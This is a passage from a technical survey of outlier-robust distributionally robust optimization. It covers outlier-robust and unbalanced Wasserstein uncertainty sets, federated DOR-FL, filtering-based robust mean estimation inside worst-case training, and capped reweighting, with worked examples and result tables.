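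The C-index measures only whether a model ranks patients correctly. A doctor who tells a patient her chance of surviving five years also needs that probability to be accurate. The integrated Brier score averages the squared error of the predicted survival probabilities over time, so lower is better. For linear models on FLC with outliers, it was 0.119 for the coupled method, 0.100 for standard Cox and 0.096 for Robust-Cox. Overall, the coupled method ranked patients as well as the other two, so its extra error must come mainly from poor calibration, meaning that the predicted probabilities do not match how often deaths occur.

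Worst-case training tends to have this effect even without outliers. In the earlier example of 1,000 identical defendants, CVaR raised the predicted probability of reoffending to 0.5, although only 30% reoffended. Trimming does not undo this, because the model still trains on the hardest part of the remaining data. On FLC with no added outliers, the coupled method's Brier score was 0.120, against 0.093 for standard Cox. This may not matter for deciding which patients to see first, but anyone who needs the probabilities would have to recalibrate them on clean data.

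## Wasserstein uncertainty sets that discard mass

Trimming ranks examples by their loss, but an example's location can also suggest that it is an outlier. A reading 50 units from all the others is suspicious whatever the model predicts for it. Ordinary Wasserstein DRO uses location poorly, because a few distant points force the user to choose a very large ball. One remedy is to measure distance in a way that ignores a small share of the probability mass.

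### Removing mass before measuring distance

Nietert, Goldfeld and Cummings, in *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport*, introduced a distance with this property. Their outlier-robust Wasserstein distance removes up to a share ε of the mass from each of two distributions and then measures the cost of moving what is left. An equivalent definition relocates a share ε of one distribution for free and charges only for moving the rest:

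W^ε(P, Q) = inf over P′ with TV(P′, P) ≤ ε of W(P′, Q).

In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 training points lie 50 units from the clean data, and the ordinary Wasserstein distance to the clean distribution is about 1. With ε = 0.02, the robust distance is about zero, and would be even if the outliers were 5,000 units away. With ε = 0.01, ten outliers remain and the distance is about 0.5.

Nietert and colleagues built a DRO problem on this distance in 2023. They assume that the clean data first move by up to ρ on average, for example through small measurement errors, and that a share ε then becomes arbitrarily wrong. The problem is

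min over θ of sup over Q ∈ G with W^ε(P_train, Q) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)].

G contains the distributions that the user considers possible for clean data. In the paper's main case, these are the distributions with a variance of at most 1 in every direction. The method takes the worst case over all plausible clean distributions, which is the cautious option that the argument from the order of moves left open.

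### Why the set needs a limit on spread

To let outliers move back towards the data, the distance ignores how far 2% of the mass moves, but this also lets clean points move away. Without G, the worst-case distribution could place 2% of its mass arbitrarily far from the data. For an unbounded loss such as absolute error, the worst-case loss would then be infinite for any linear model.

A limit on the variance prevents this. If a share q of a distribution lies D units from the rest, it contributes q(1 − q)D² to the variance. With q = 0.02, this contribution stays below 1 only if D is at most about 7.1, so a cluster of 2% at 50 units cannot belong to a clean distribution in G. The same limit applies to real groups, so the guarantee no longer holds if 2% of the population actually lies 50 units from everyone else.

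The variance limit is awkward to compute with because the distributions that satisfy it do not form a convex set. For example, distributions concentrated at 0 and at 10 each have zero variance, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 25. Nietert and colleagues therefore fix a centre z₀ and require the average squared distance from it to be at most σ². This average is linear in Q, so the set is convex. They also use a one-sided version of the Wasserstein distance, which removes mass only from the training data.

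The centre has to be a robust estimate, since a single outlier can move the ordinary mean arbitrarily far. Nietert and colleagues use a trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values of each coordinate and averages the rest. In d dimensions its error can be of order √d, about as large as the typical distance between a clean point and the true mean. The user can enlarge σ to allow for this error, and the centre only has to be accurate enough to identify points that are very far away.

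### The dual formula term by term

The worst case ranges over infinitely many distributions. Nietert and colleagues prove that, for the Wasserstein-1 distance, it equals

inf over λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0 of { λ₁σ² + λ₂ρ + CVaR_{1−ε}[ sup over z of ( ℓ(θ; z) − λ₁‖z − z₀‖² − λ₂‖z − Z‖ ) ] }.

The inner supremum lets each training example Z move to the point z that maximises the loss minus two penalties, which are λ₂ times the distance moved and λ₁ times the squared distance from z to the centre. CVaR with a tail of 1 − ε then averages the highest 1 − ε fraction of these adjusted losses and drops the rest. The terms λ₁σ² and λ₂ρ are the two limits, σ² and ρ, multiplied by their penalty weights, and the infimum finds the weights at which the worst case respects both limits. With ε = 0 and σ = ∞, the formula becomes the usual dual of Wasserstein DRO.

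Dropping the examples with the lowest adjusted losses can remove outliers, because a distant example has a large penalty subtracted from its loss, which makes its adjusted loss low even when its original loss is high.

We can use the earlier training set of 1,000 examples to see how far away an outlier must be for this to happen. Suppose every clean example lies one unit from the centre, σ² = 2, ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0, so no examples move. The 20 outliers have a loss of 5 each.

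| Treatment of the 20 outliers | Outliers' share of weight | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on spread | 2.04% | 0.380 |
| Limit on spread, outliers at 5 units | 2.04% | 0.380 |
| Limit on spread, outliers at 10 units | 1.01% | 0.330 |
| Limit on spread, outliers at 50 units | 0.04% | 0.284 |
| Trimming the 20 highest losses | 0% | 0.282 |

At 50 units, each outlier has a squared distance of 2,500, so the outliers can hold at most 1/2,499 of the weight before the average squared distance exceeds 2. In the dual, the optimal multiplier is λ₁ ≈ 0.0019, which reduces an outlier's adjusted loss to about 5 − 4.8 = 0.2, no higher than a majority example's. At 5 units the limit has no effect, and the outliers start to lose weight only beyond about 7 units.

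The same mechanism corrects the regression example in which a tenth of the points lie on a line of slope −20. Under ERM, the outliers determine the fit because lowering the slope reduces their contribution to the average loss by 1.6 per unit. With ρ = 0, the centre at the origin and σ² = 4 (twice the clean data's average squared distance), the outliers can reduce the worst-case loss by at most 0.03 per unit of slope, while the clean points raise it by at least 0.57. The fitted slope is therefore 1 and the excess risk is zero, compared with about 17 for ERM.

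### How much excess risk can remain

The general guarantee follows from a short argument. If the clean distribution is in the uncertainty set, the chosen model's loss on it is at most that model's worst-case loss. Training picks the model with the lowest worst-case loss, so that worst-case loss is at most the worst-case loss of the model that is best on clean data. The remaining step is to show that every distribution in the set is close to the clean one.

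Any such distribution is within robust distance ρ of the training data, and so is the clean distribution. After discarding a share 2ε of the mass, the two are therefore at most 2ρ apart. Restoring the discarded mass can add only a limited distance, because both distributions belong to G. Nietert and colleagues obtain

excess risk ≤ L × (cρ + 2τ).

L is the steepest slope of the best model's loss, and c is slightly more than 2 when ε is small. τ is the farthest a distribution in G can move, in Wasserstein distance, when it loses a share 2ε of its mass and the rest is scaled up. Only the best model's slope matters, whereas the DORO theorems need a moment condition on the losses of all candidate models.

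The size of τ depends on the tails that G permits. A distribution with a variance of 1 in each of d directions has an average squared distance of d from its mean. A share ε of it can then lie about √(d/ε) away, and moving that share to the centre costs ε × √(d/ε) = √(dε). The excess risk is therefore at most of order

L × (ρ + √(dε)).

With ε = 0.02, √(dε) is 0.45 in 10 dimensions and 4.5 in 1,000. The constants in the proof raise the 0.45 to about 5.3, which is more than the typical distance of 3.2 between a clean point and the mean, so the formula is more useful for showing how the error grows than for predicting it. If the clean data have tails as thin as a normal distribution's, the outlier term falls to the order of ε√(d + log(1/ε)), which in 10 dimensions is 0.07 instead of 0.45.

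No method can improve on the order of the bound in general. For any slope L, Nietert and colleagues construct a family of regression problems in which every decision rule has excess risk of at least a constant times L(ρ + √(dε)) on some pair of clean and contaminated distributions.

The outlier term improves to order √(kε), again with a matching lower bound, for losses that depend on the data only through k features, each a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. In linear regression with one output, the loss depends only on the prediction error, so k = 1. With ε = 0.02, √(kε) is about 0.14, however many inputs the model has.

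The computable version of this improvement has stricter requirements. It limits the variance in every direction instead of the total squared distance, and it needs a centre whose error does not grow with d. It also covers only Huber contamination.

In both versions, the radius must also cover sampling error, the distance between the sample and the population. For general distributions, this distance shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d), so halving it in 10 dimensions takes 1,024 times as much data. Nietert and colleagues show that a much smaller radius is enough for some well-behaved distributions, as in ordinary Wasserstein DRO.

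### Tests on regression and classification

For losses made of a limited number of linear pieces, such as absolute error, the dual becomes a finite convex problem that standard software can solve. Nietert and colleagues used this to test a ten-dimensional version of the regression example, with nine inputs and one output. They corrupted a tenth of the examples by multiplying the inputs by 8 and the output by −64, and also shifted the outputs by 0.1. They did 20 runs for each sample size, which ranged from 10 to 100 examples.

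The method had low excess risk when the assumed ε was 0.1, the true value, and when it was 0.2, as the theory predicts for any value that is not too small. A user who is unsure of the contamination level should therefore guess high, at least on data like these. Halving or doubling the radius made little difference. A further test used multipliers of 100 and −10,000 on samples of only 20 examples, in 5 to 40 dimensions, to show the advantage of limiting the variance in every direction.

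For classification, they generated inputs from a normal distribution, labelled them with a linear rule, and multiplied the inputs of a tenth of the examples by −100 while keeping the labels. The robust method again did better than ordinary Wasserstein DRO, but by less than in regression. In this design, the outliers can raise the ordinary method's excess risk only by a bounded amount.

They also tested regression with three outputs. The sum of three absolute errors has 2³ = 8 linear pieces, and the number doubles with each additional output, so this way of solving the problem is practical only when there are few outputs.

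In all these tests, the clean data follow an exact linear rule and the outliers lie far from them, which is where a limit on spread should help most. The main regression test is less extreme than it looks, however, because with one input ERM follows the outliers only if the multiplier exceeds 9. The test uses 8, so an ordinary method would probably recover the clean rule with enough data. With ten or fewer outliers, which line is fitted depends on chance in many samples.

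### The CVaR objection

Li and colleagues object to using these sets for contaminated training data mainly because of what happens when the population does not shift. With ρ = 0, a user who knows little about the spread of the clean data might let σ grow without limit. Both penalties in the dual then disappear from the adjusted losses, and the objective becomes CVaR with a tail of 1 − ε.

In the 1,000-point example, this drops 20 majority examples and keeps every outlier:

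(860 × 0.2 + 100 × 1 + 20 × 5) / 980 = 0.380.

Trimming the highest losses gives 0.282, and ERM's average is 0.376. The method therefore gives outliers slightly more weight than ERM does in this limit, so it fails the no-shift check.

The theorems in the 2023 paper provide a reply. Letting σ grow without limit removes the only information the method can use to recognise outliers. The original definition already takes the worst case over distributions in G, and the excess-risk bound depends on this restriction, although Li and colleagues describe the moment condition as an aid to computation. With the condition in place, the worst-case loss with outliers at 50 units is 0.284, close to the trimmed value. The excess-risk bound still holds at ρ = 0, where it is of order L√(dε).

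A user doesn't have to know σ in advance either. Nietert and colleagues show that if ε is known, one can start with a small σ and double it until some distribution satisfies all the constraints. This overshoots by at most a factor of two. If σ is known instead, a similar search can find ε. If neither is known, no method can meaningfully separate outliers from clean data. They also prove that effective learning is impossible in general without knowing the radius, which is how far the clean data may have moved.

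Their theorem also does not prescribe ρ = 0 for the computable version when an adversary can replace examples. Even without a shift, the radius must include a term of order √(dε), because the adversary may have deleted clean examples that the one-sided distance cannot restore.

Li and colleagues raise two further objections that are harder to dismiss. The first concerns estimating a mean with squared error. The moment condition keeps the worst case finite; without it, the worst case would be infinite, as it is over an ordinary Wasserstein-1 ball. But the slope of squared error is unbounded, so the guarantee has to use the Wasserstein-2 distance, and under a variance limit the resulting bound does not shrink as ε falls. It allows an error of order √d in the estimated mean, which is no better than the guarantee for the trimmed mean that the method starts from.

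The other objection is that the bound depends on the dimension. The result for k features largely answers this objection for linear models with one output. For losses that depend on many features, the lower bound shows that the dependence is unavoidable without further assumptions. Li and colleagues' own method uses robust mean estimation and avoids the dependence, but for a narrower class of models.

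### Wrong labels on ordinary inputs

Many outliers are close to other data points. A clear photograph of a common landbird mislabelled as a waterbird has ordinary inputs, so a limit on spread does not exclude it. This case corresponds to the table row with outliers at 5 units, where the outliers keep all their weight.

The method hardly amplifies such errors, because no example's weight can grow by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ε). The outliers' share can rise only from 2% to 2.04%, compared with 20% under CVaR with α = 0.1. The same cap means the minority's share can rise only from 10% to 10.2%, so the method gives a small group little protection against a change in its share of the population, although it does protect against changes in the examples themselves.

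Regression is easier in this respect because a grossly wrong output is a distant value, whereas classification labels take only a few values. To keep the problem convex in their classification experiment, Nietert and colleagues set the distance between different labels to infinity. Removing 2% of the mass from one class changes the class proportions, and under that distance no finite movement can restore them. τ is therefore infinite, and the excess-risk bound gives no guarantee against flipped labels.

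A separate centre for each class might catch some of these errors, since a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird may look unlike the real waterbirds. But a real waterbird photographed on land may also look unlike the rest.

### A price on discarded mass

The robust distance allows the user to discard exactly a share ε for free and nothing beyond it. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-Robust Distributionally Robust Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, replace this limit with a price. Their unbalanced Wasserstein distance is

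UW(Q‖P) = inf over P̄ of { W(Q, P̄) + β × KL(P̄‖P) }.

Reweighting the training distribution P into P̄ adds β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence to the distance, and moving mass from P̄ to Q then adds the usual Wasserstein distance. Dropping 2% of the data gives a divergence of log(1/0.98), or about 0.02, wherever the dropped points lie. With β = 1, the clean distribution in the example with outliers at 50 units is therefore about 0.02 from the training data instead of 1, so a small ball contains it.

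The small ball also contains the contaminated training distribution, and the worst case will favour the outliers if their losses are high. Wang, Shen and colleagues therefore subtract a score h(z) from the loss. The user designs h from prior knowledge to be large for suspected outliers. One choice is the distance from a robust estimate of the clean mean.

The problem with a fixed radius is hard to solve, so they fix a price λ on the distance instead. Training then minimises

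E_P[ exp( sup over z of { ℓ(θ; z) − h(z) − λc(z, Z) } / (λβ) ) ],

where c(z, Z) is the cost of moving a training example Z to z. If moving is expensive, z stays at Z, and the example's gradient has a weight proportional to exp(ℓ/(λβ)) × exp(−h/(λβ)). The first factor is the exponential weighting that gave the outliers 69% of the weight in the 1,000-point example. The second factor can undo it.

When λβ = 1 and the score is 5 for the outliers and 0 for everyone else, the outliers' share falls from 69% to 1.5% and the minority's rises from 6% to 20%. If the score is 5 for both groups, the minority's share falls to 0.2%. The protection therefore depends on how well the score separates outliers from the minority.

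Both parts of the method are necessary. Wang, Shen and colleagues report that leaving out the prior knowledge can give worse results than traditional DRO. In the lecture slides *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025), Shen and Zavlanos consider adding h to ordinary Wasserstein DRO instead, but reject this because the ball would still have to be very large to include the clean distribution. Adding h to ordinary DRO also does little when examples barely move, because h does not depend on θ, so subtracting it from an average leaves the best model unchanged. In this method, h is inside an exponential, where it becomes a factor that changes each example's influence.

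Wang, Shen and colleagues argue that their method is less sensitive than the 2023 method to a wrong guess of ε, because it reduces weights smoothly instead of dropping a fixed share. It also trains by stochastic gradient descent, whereas the convex problem of Nietert and colleagues gains constraints with every training example. In their regression and classification tests, the new method was more robust to outliers and took less computation. However, Li and colleagues note that it has no bound on the estimation error. The user also has to choose β, λ and the scale of h, so the method replaces one uncertain setting with several.

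### Training on data that stay with their owners

In federated learning, several clients, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. Outliers are harder to remove because nobody can inspect the combined dataset, and readings that are normal at one hospital may look wrong at another. Wang, Yi and colleagues extended the unbalanced method to federated learning in 2025 and called the result DOR-FL. Their objective takes the worst case over both the clients' shares of the population and the distributions near the resulting mixture.

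In each round, every client draws an example, searches for the nearby alteration that most increases the example's loss minus its score, and updates its model using the exponential weight. A central server then averages the clients' models, giving more weight to clients whose examples have high exponential values. After T rounds, the gap to the best objective value is of order 1/√T, plus an error from the inexact search.

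The proof assumes that the loss minus the score is concave in the data. The experiments use logistic loss, which is convex in the inputs. A strong quadratic score can make the difference concave, but the score in the experiment on real data does not.

They compared DOR-FL with three federated DRO methods that don't protect against outliers. AFL guards against changes in the clients' shares, WAFL uses a Wasserstein ball, and GDRFL combines the two. In a simulation, three clients had 100, 200 and 500 examples with five features each. Between 5% and 10% of each client's examples were multiplied by 7, 8 or 9, and the rest were shifted slightly. The score was the squared distance from a robust estimate of the mean. The real data came from the Adult dataset, with clients defined by race. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

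| Method | Simulation, overall | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Adult, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | – | – | – | 83.1 |
| AFL | 61.5 | 61.9 | 64.1 | 60.4 | 81.7 |
| WAFL | 77.1 | 69.2 | 74.0 | 79.9 | 76.7 |
| GDRFL | 74.5 | 67.0 | 73.8 | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| DOR-FL | 95.4 | 84.6 | 91.3 | 99.2 | 84.6 |

The gain in the simulation was large, and accuracy stayed high even when the estimated mean was five standard deviations from the true one. But the outliers were again extreme values, which a simple filter might have caught before training. A comparison with ordinary DRO on filtered data would show how much the new distance adds.

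On the Adult data, the three other DRO methods did worse than ERM, while DOR-FL did 1.5 points better and had the highest accuracy in every racial group. The score here uses prior knowledge to flag individual examples with suspicious labels. It is high for people with a capital gain above about $20,000 whose recorded income is at most $50,000, which is a rare combination in the data. A limit on distance from the centre would not account for this combination of input and label.

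Wang, Yi and colleagues did not add errors to these data, and nothing shows that the flagged records are wrong. Someone with a capital gain of $25,000 and a salary of $20,000 would fit the description. Only a few records are affected, so the score may not explain all of DOR-FL's five-point lead over GDRFL. Running DOR-FL with the score set to zero would separate the score's effect from the other differences between the methods.

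## Robust mean estimation inside the worst-case problem

The methods in the previous section change the uncertainty set so that it tolerates outliers. Li and colleagues, who argue that such sets handle contaminated training data badly, keep an ordinary Wasserstein ball and centre it on the clean distribution P₀:

min over θ of sup over Q with W(P₀, Q) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)].

P₀ is unknown because an adversary may have replaced a share ε of the training examples. The method therefore rewrites the problem so that fitting the model needs only one kind of average over the clean data, and then estimates that average robustly.

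### Turning the worst case into a penalty

Logistic regression predicts a label y, either +1 or −1, from the sign of θ·x, the sum of the inputs x, each multiplied by its coefficient in θ. Its loss is log(1 + exp(−yθ·x)). The margin, yθ·x, is positive when the prediction is right. Suppose the worst case may alter the inputs but not the labels.

Moving an input by a distance t lowers its margin by at most ‖θ‖t, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the coefficient vector. The loss never rises faster than the margin falls, so it rises by at most ‖θ‖t. The examples move by at most ρ on average, so the average loss can rise by at most ρ‖θ‖.

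The worst case can get arbitrarily close to this limit by moving a few examples very far. In the table, every example starts with a margin of 2, and ‖θ‖ = 5 and ρ = 0.1, so the limit is 0.5.

| Share of examples moved | Distance moved | New margin | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 1 | −3 | 0.29 |
| 1% | 10 | −48 | 0.48 |
| 0.1% | 100 | −498 | 0.50 |

The worst-case loss for logistic regression is therefore exactly

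average loss + ρ‖θ‖.

In *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017) proved results of this kind for many common losses. If the steepest slope of the loss is ζ, the penalty becomes ρζ‖θ‖. The formula covers absolute error, the hinge loss of support vector machines, and the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The norm depends on how the user measures distance. For example, if distance is the largest change in any single input, the penalty uses the sum of the absolute coefficients.

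The penalty contains no data, so outliers can distort only the average loss.

### Where the outliers get in

To reduce the average loss, training needs to know how it changes with θ. The answer is a weighted average of the inputs,

(1/N) Σ sᵢxᵢ,

where sᵢ is the slope of example i's loss at the current prediction. For logistic regression, sᵢ always lies between −1 and 1. A corrupted example can have an enormous input, but its slope is limited.

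In the earlier regression example, a tenth of the points lie on a line of slope −20. The loss is the absolute error, so each sᵢ is +1 or −1. For a fitted slope between −20 and 1, the products sᵢxᵢ average about −0.8 among the clean points and +16 among the outliers. Their ordinary average over all points is 0.9 × (−0.8) + 0.1 × 16 = 0.88, which is positive, so training lowers the fitted slope towards −20. Without the outliers, the average would be −0.8 and training would raise the slope towards the correct value of 1.

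### Outliers that look ordinary one at a time

In one dimension, a median or a trimmed mean would solve this problem, but in high dimensions outliers can shift the mean without any of them looking unusual. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes this as the main difficulty of the field.

Suppose clean points have 100 independent standard normal coordinates, and a tenth of the data are outliers at (1, 1, …, 1). Each outlier coordinate is only one standard deviation from the clean mean, and the outliers are 10 units from it overall, about as far as a typical clean point. Together, the outliers still move the mean by 1. Taking the median of each coordinate does even worse, because each median moves by about 0.14, which gives a Euclidean error of about 1.4 over 100 coordinates.

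Trimming by loss fails too. With squared error and a model that starts at the contaminated mean, each outlier has a loss of 81, while clean points have an average loss of about 101. The points with the highest losses are all clean. Li and colleagues use an example with the same geometry to argue that DORO's algorithm can drift towards the outliers.

The outliers can be detected as a group. The variance of the data along the diagonal from the origin to (1, 1, …, 1) is 9.9, compared with about 1 for clean data. More generally, a share ε of outliers at a distance D from the clean mean shifts the mean by εD and adds about εD² to the variance in that direction, so outliers cannot shift the mean much without increasing the variance.

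### Filtering in two dimensions

In a small example, the clean data are nine points on a grid, with each coordinate taking the values −1, 0 and 1. Their mean is (0, 0) and their variance is 0.67 in every direction. A tenth point is an outlier.

| Position of the outlier | Shift in the mean | Variance along the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| (2, 2) | 0.28 | 1.32 |
| (4, 4) | 0.57 | 3.48 |
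| (10, 10) | 1.41 | 18.60 |

The outlier at (10, 10) is obvious and does ten times as much damage as the one at (1, 1), which is impossible to detect but has little effect.

Filtering uses this connection to remove harmful points. The version that Li and colleagues use repeats four steps:

1. Compute the weighted mean and find the direction in which the data vary most.
2. Score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
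3. Reduce the weights of the highest-scoring points, which together hold at least a share ε of the weight. The larger the score, the larger the reduction, and the top point loses all its weight.
4. Stop once more than 2ε of the total weight is gone, and return the last mean computed.

With the outlier at (4, 4) and ε = 0.1, the first mean is (0.4, 0.4) and the direction is the diagonal. The outlier scores 25.9 and the most extreme clean point, (−1, −1), scores 3.9. The filter removes the outlier, so the next mean is (0, 0). The second pass removes some clean points, which takes the total removed past the limit, so the filter returns (0, 0).

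Filters can remove clean points, so the guarantee requires that losing a few of them changes the mean and variance only slightly. A set is (ε, δ)-stable if removing any share ε of its points moves the mean by at most δ and changes the variance in any direction by at most δ²/ε. In the grid, removing any one of the nine points moves the mean by at most 0.18. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) gives a general bound for data scaled so that the clean variance is 1. If the contaminated data have a variance of at most 1 + λ in every direction, their mean is within order δ + √(ελ) of the clean mean.

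Stability is a mild condition for large samples. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) shows that if the variance is bounded in every direction, most of a large enough sample forms a stable set. In that case, δ is of order √ε and the error of the robust mean is of order σ√ε, where σ² is the largest variance of the clean data in any direction. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why no method can achieve a smaller order of error when only a bound on the variance is known.

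### One round of the algorithm

Training has to average the products sᵢxᵢ. The slopes sᵢ change in every round and depend on the model, which the outliers may already have influenced. Li and colleagues therefore prove that multiplying the points in a stable set by any bounded numbers gives another set stable enough for filtering.

Their algorithm treats the slopes as variables of their own. This is possible because a convex loss is the highest of its tangent lines, so each example's loss can be written as a maximum over its slope. Training then minimises over θ and maximises over the slopes. This also works for absolute error and hinge loss, which have corners where the slope is not unique. Each round has four steps:

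1. Extend each slope's most recent change a little further, which speeds up convergence.
2. Multiply each input by its extended slope and pass the products to the filter, which returns a robust average z.
3. Choose new coefficients that make z·θ plus the penalty small while staying close to the previous coefficients.
4. Move each sᵢ towards the slope of example i's loss at the new prediction.

The final model averages the coefficients over all rounds. The number of rounds is proportional to 1/√ε, because further optimisation would not remove the error that the outliers cause.

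Only the coefficient update needs a robust estimate, because only that update combines examples. The slope update computes each example's slope separately, so for given coefficients, a corrupted example gets a wrong slope but doesn't change the slope of any clean example. The next round therefore starts with the same small share of wrong products, which the filter can handle again.

The proof makes this precise by comparing the algorithm with a hypothetical run on stable, clean data. The two runs have identical coefficients in every round, and their slopes differ only for the bad examples. The proof also treats as bad up to another fraction ε of the examples, which are clean but have very distant inputs, so the filter assumes a contamination level of 2ε.

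Filtering the inputs once before training may be enough. If the remaining inputs have a variance of order σ² in every direction, a remaining share ε of bad examples with slopes of at most ζ can change the average of the products by at most order ζσ√ε. This is the same order as the error of the filter in step 2, and ordinary software could do the rest of the training. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020) filters the inputs this way for regression, but without a worst case over population shifts.

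### The guarantee, at 1% and at 4%

With high probability, the worst-case loss of the fitted model on clean data exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

C × σζ√ε × ‖θ*‖.

θ* is the best coefficient vector and C is a constant that Li and colleagues do not specify. The theorem assumes that

- the loss is convex, has a slope of at most ζ, and depends on the inputs only through θ·x;
- the variance of the clean inputs is at most σ² in every direction;
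- the sample size is of order d/ε, where d is the number of inputs, multiplied by log d and by the square of a limit on ‖θ‖.

The user also has to know ε, σ and an upper limit on the distance between the starting coefficients and the best ones. A search that repeatedly halves this limit removes the need to know the exact distance, but it requires more training runs and adds a small error.

If contamination rises from 1% to 4%, √ε rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the bound doubles. The required sample size falls to a quarter of what it was, because a looser bound takes fewer samples to reach.

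The bound can be weak in absolute terms. For logistic regression with σ = 1 and ‖θ*‖ = 5, even if C is only 1, the bound is 0.5 at 1% contamination and 1.0 at 4%. A model with all its coefficients at zero has a worst-case loss of log 2, or 0.69, whatever the data, so the guarantee at 4% is not useful. The bound is more informative when the best coefficients are small, and a larger radius ρ helps because it penalises large coefficients.

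The theorem's main strength is that it assumes nothing about the labels. It therefore covers mislabelled examples with ordinary inputs, for which the outlier-robust Wasserstein sets gave no guarantee in classification. A wrong label can reverse the sign of a slope, but the product sᵢxᵢ stays an ordinary size. The example's influence is therefore limited, and the bound holds even if the filter keeps it, as it may well do.

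The method also passes both of Li and colleagues' sanity checks, the one for no shift and the one for no outliers.

The paper contains no experiments, so it does not show how large C is in practice or whether filtering in every round does better than filtering once.

### Problems the method does not cover

The method relies on a penalty that does not depend on the data, and few models have one. For neural networks, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues could only approximate the worst case by a penalty. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao and Chen, 2017) covers a much broader class of losses, but its penalty matches the worst case only asymptotically. That penalty is based on the gradient of the loss, which generally depends on the data, so outliers could distort the penalty as well. The convergence proof also excludes neural networks because their losses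 are non-convex.

Squared error grows too steeply to use with the ordinary Wasserstein distance. With the Wasserstein-2 distance, the square root of the worst-case loss is the root mean squared error plus ρ‖θ‖. However, this expression is not a sum with one term per example, so Li and colleagues' algorithm does not apply.

The theorem also assumes that labels stay fixed when the population shifts. It allows wrong labels in the training data but not a later change in how inputs relate to labels. In regression with Euclidean distance, replacing ‖θ‖ with √(‖θ‖² + 1) extends the penalty to changes in the outputs, though Li and colleagues analyse only changes in the inputs.

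Finally, the method does not extend to f-divergence sets such as CVaR, where outliers affect the weights as well as the average. This seriously limits its use for protecting small groups. In the waterbird data, for example, it would not give more weight to the 56 waterbirds on land.

### A single neuron with known groups

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, begin to address both non-convex models and small groups. Their model is a single neuron, which applies a fixed function to θ·x, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. They minimise the squared error on the worst mixture of known groups, with an optional penalty for mixtures whose weights are far from equal.

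The noise model is narrower than in the 2025 theorem. Labels may be wrong in any way, but the inputs must be clean and every example must have the right group label. The inputs must also have thin tails and vary enough in every direction.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time. On the mixture of groups that is worst for the best neuron, the fitted neuron's loss is guaranteed to be at most a constant times the best neuron's loss on its worst group, plus a small error. Even with one group, no polynomial-time algorithm can bring the constant down to 1 in this setting. The constant in the theorem is many thousands even for normally distributed inputs, and Cao and colleagues did not try to reduce it.

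This guarantee also depends on how wrong the labels are, whereas the 2025 bound depends only on how many examples are wrong. If 2% of a group's labels are off by 10 and the best neuron fits the rest perfectly, its loss on that group is 0.02 × 10² = 2, and the guarantee allows a large multiple of 2. The guarantee is also of little use for the waterbird experiment with flipped labels, because even the best model has a high loss on the smallest group when most labels there are wrong.

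Cao and colleagues tested their group-weight update on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, treating each source of training text as a group. After 92.4 million tokens of further training, average accuracy on 11 tasks was 49.9%, compared with 48.9% for an existing reweighting method. About two thirds of the gain came from one task of yes-or-no questions. Cao and colleagues added no label noise and reported no worst-group results, so the experiment shows that the update works at this scale but does not test its robustness to outliers.

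## Capping the influence of single examples

A method can keep suspicious examples rather than discard them, and limit how much any one example can change the model. An example's influence on the model is its weight times the gradient of its loss. A method can cap either the weight or the loss used to compute it. Some methods instead restrict where the worst-case distribution can place new probability mass.

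### Why CVaR's weight cap is not enough

CVaR's cap of 1/α limits each example's weight but not how many outliers can reach the cap. Lowering the cap reduces the outliers' weight, but it also reduces the minority's. In the earlier training set of 1,000 examples, lowering it from 10 to 5 cuts the outliers' share of the weight from 20% to 10% and the minority's from 80% to 50%.

Capping an example's weight also leaves its gradient unlimited. Suppose we estimate a mean by minimising squared error, and 999 readings are 0 while one is wrongly recorded as 1,000. ERM returns 1. CVaR with α = 0.1 gives the false reading 1% of the weight and returns 10. If the false reading were 10,000, CVaR would return 100, although its weight would still be 1%.

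### Capping the loss inside the weight

Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, start from the exponential weights of Kullback–Leibler DRO and cap the loss inside the exponential:

w = exp( min(ℓ, τ) / (τ + 1) ).

Once an example's loss exceeds the cap τ, any further increase no longer raises its weight. The example still contributes its own gradient, so the model can still learn from it. If training minimised min(ℓ, τ) instead, every example above the cap would have a gradient of zero and would no longer affect the model, much as in trimming.

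The exponent is always below 1, so no example can weigh more than e (about 2.7) times as much as an example with zero loss. In the 1,000-point example with τ = 1, the outliers get 3% of the weight, compared with 69% under uncapped exponential weights. But the minority's share rises only from 10% to 14%. A group with 1% of the data can never get more than about 2.7% of the weight, whereas CVaR with α = 0.01 could give it all the weight.

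The cap improved accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The method reached 79.1% with the cap and at best about a percentage point less without it, while ERM reached 78.4%. Kumar and colleagues also flipped labels at random in CIFAR-10 and compared the method with the tilted loss, an uncapped exponential objective described below. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

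| Labels flipped | ERM | Uncapped exponential | Capped exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| 20% | 76.8 | 58.7 | 90.7 |
| 40% | 70.8 | 73.2 | 88.9 |

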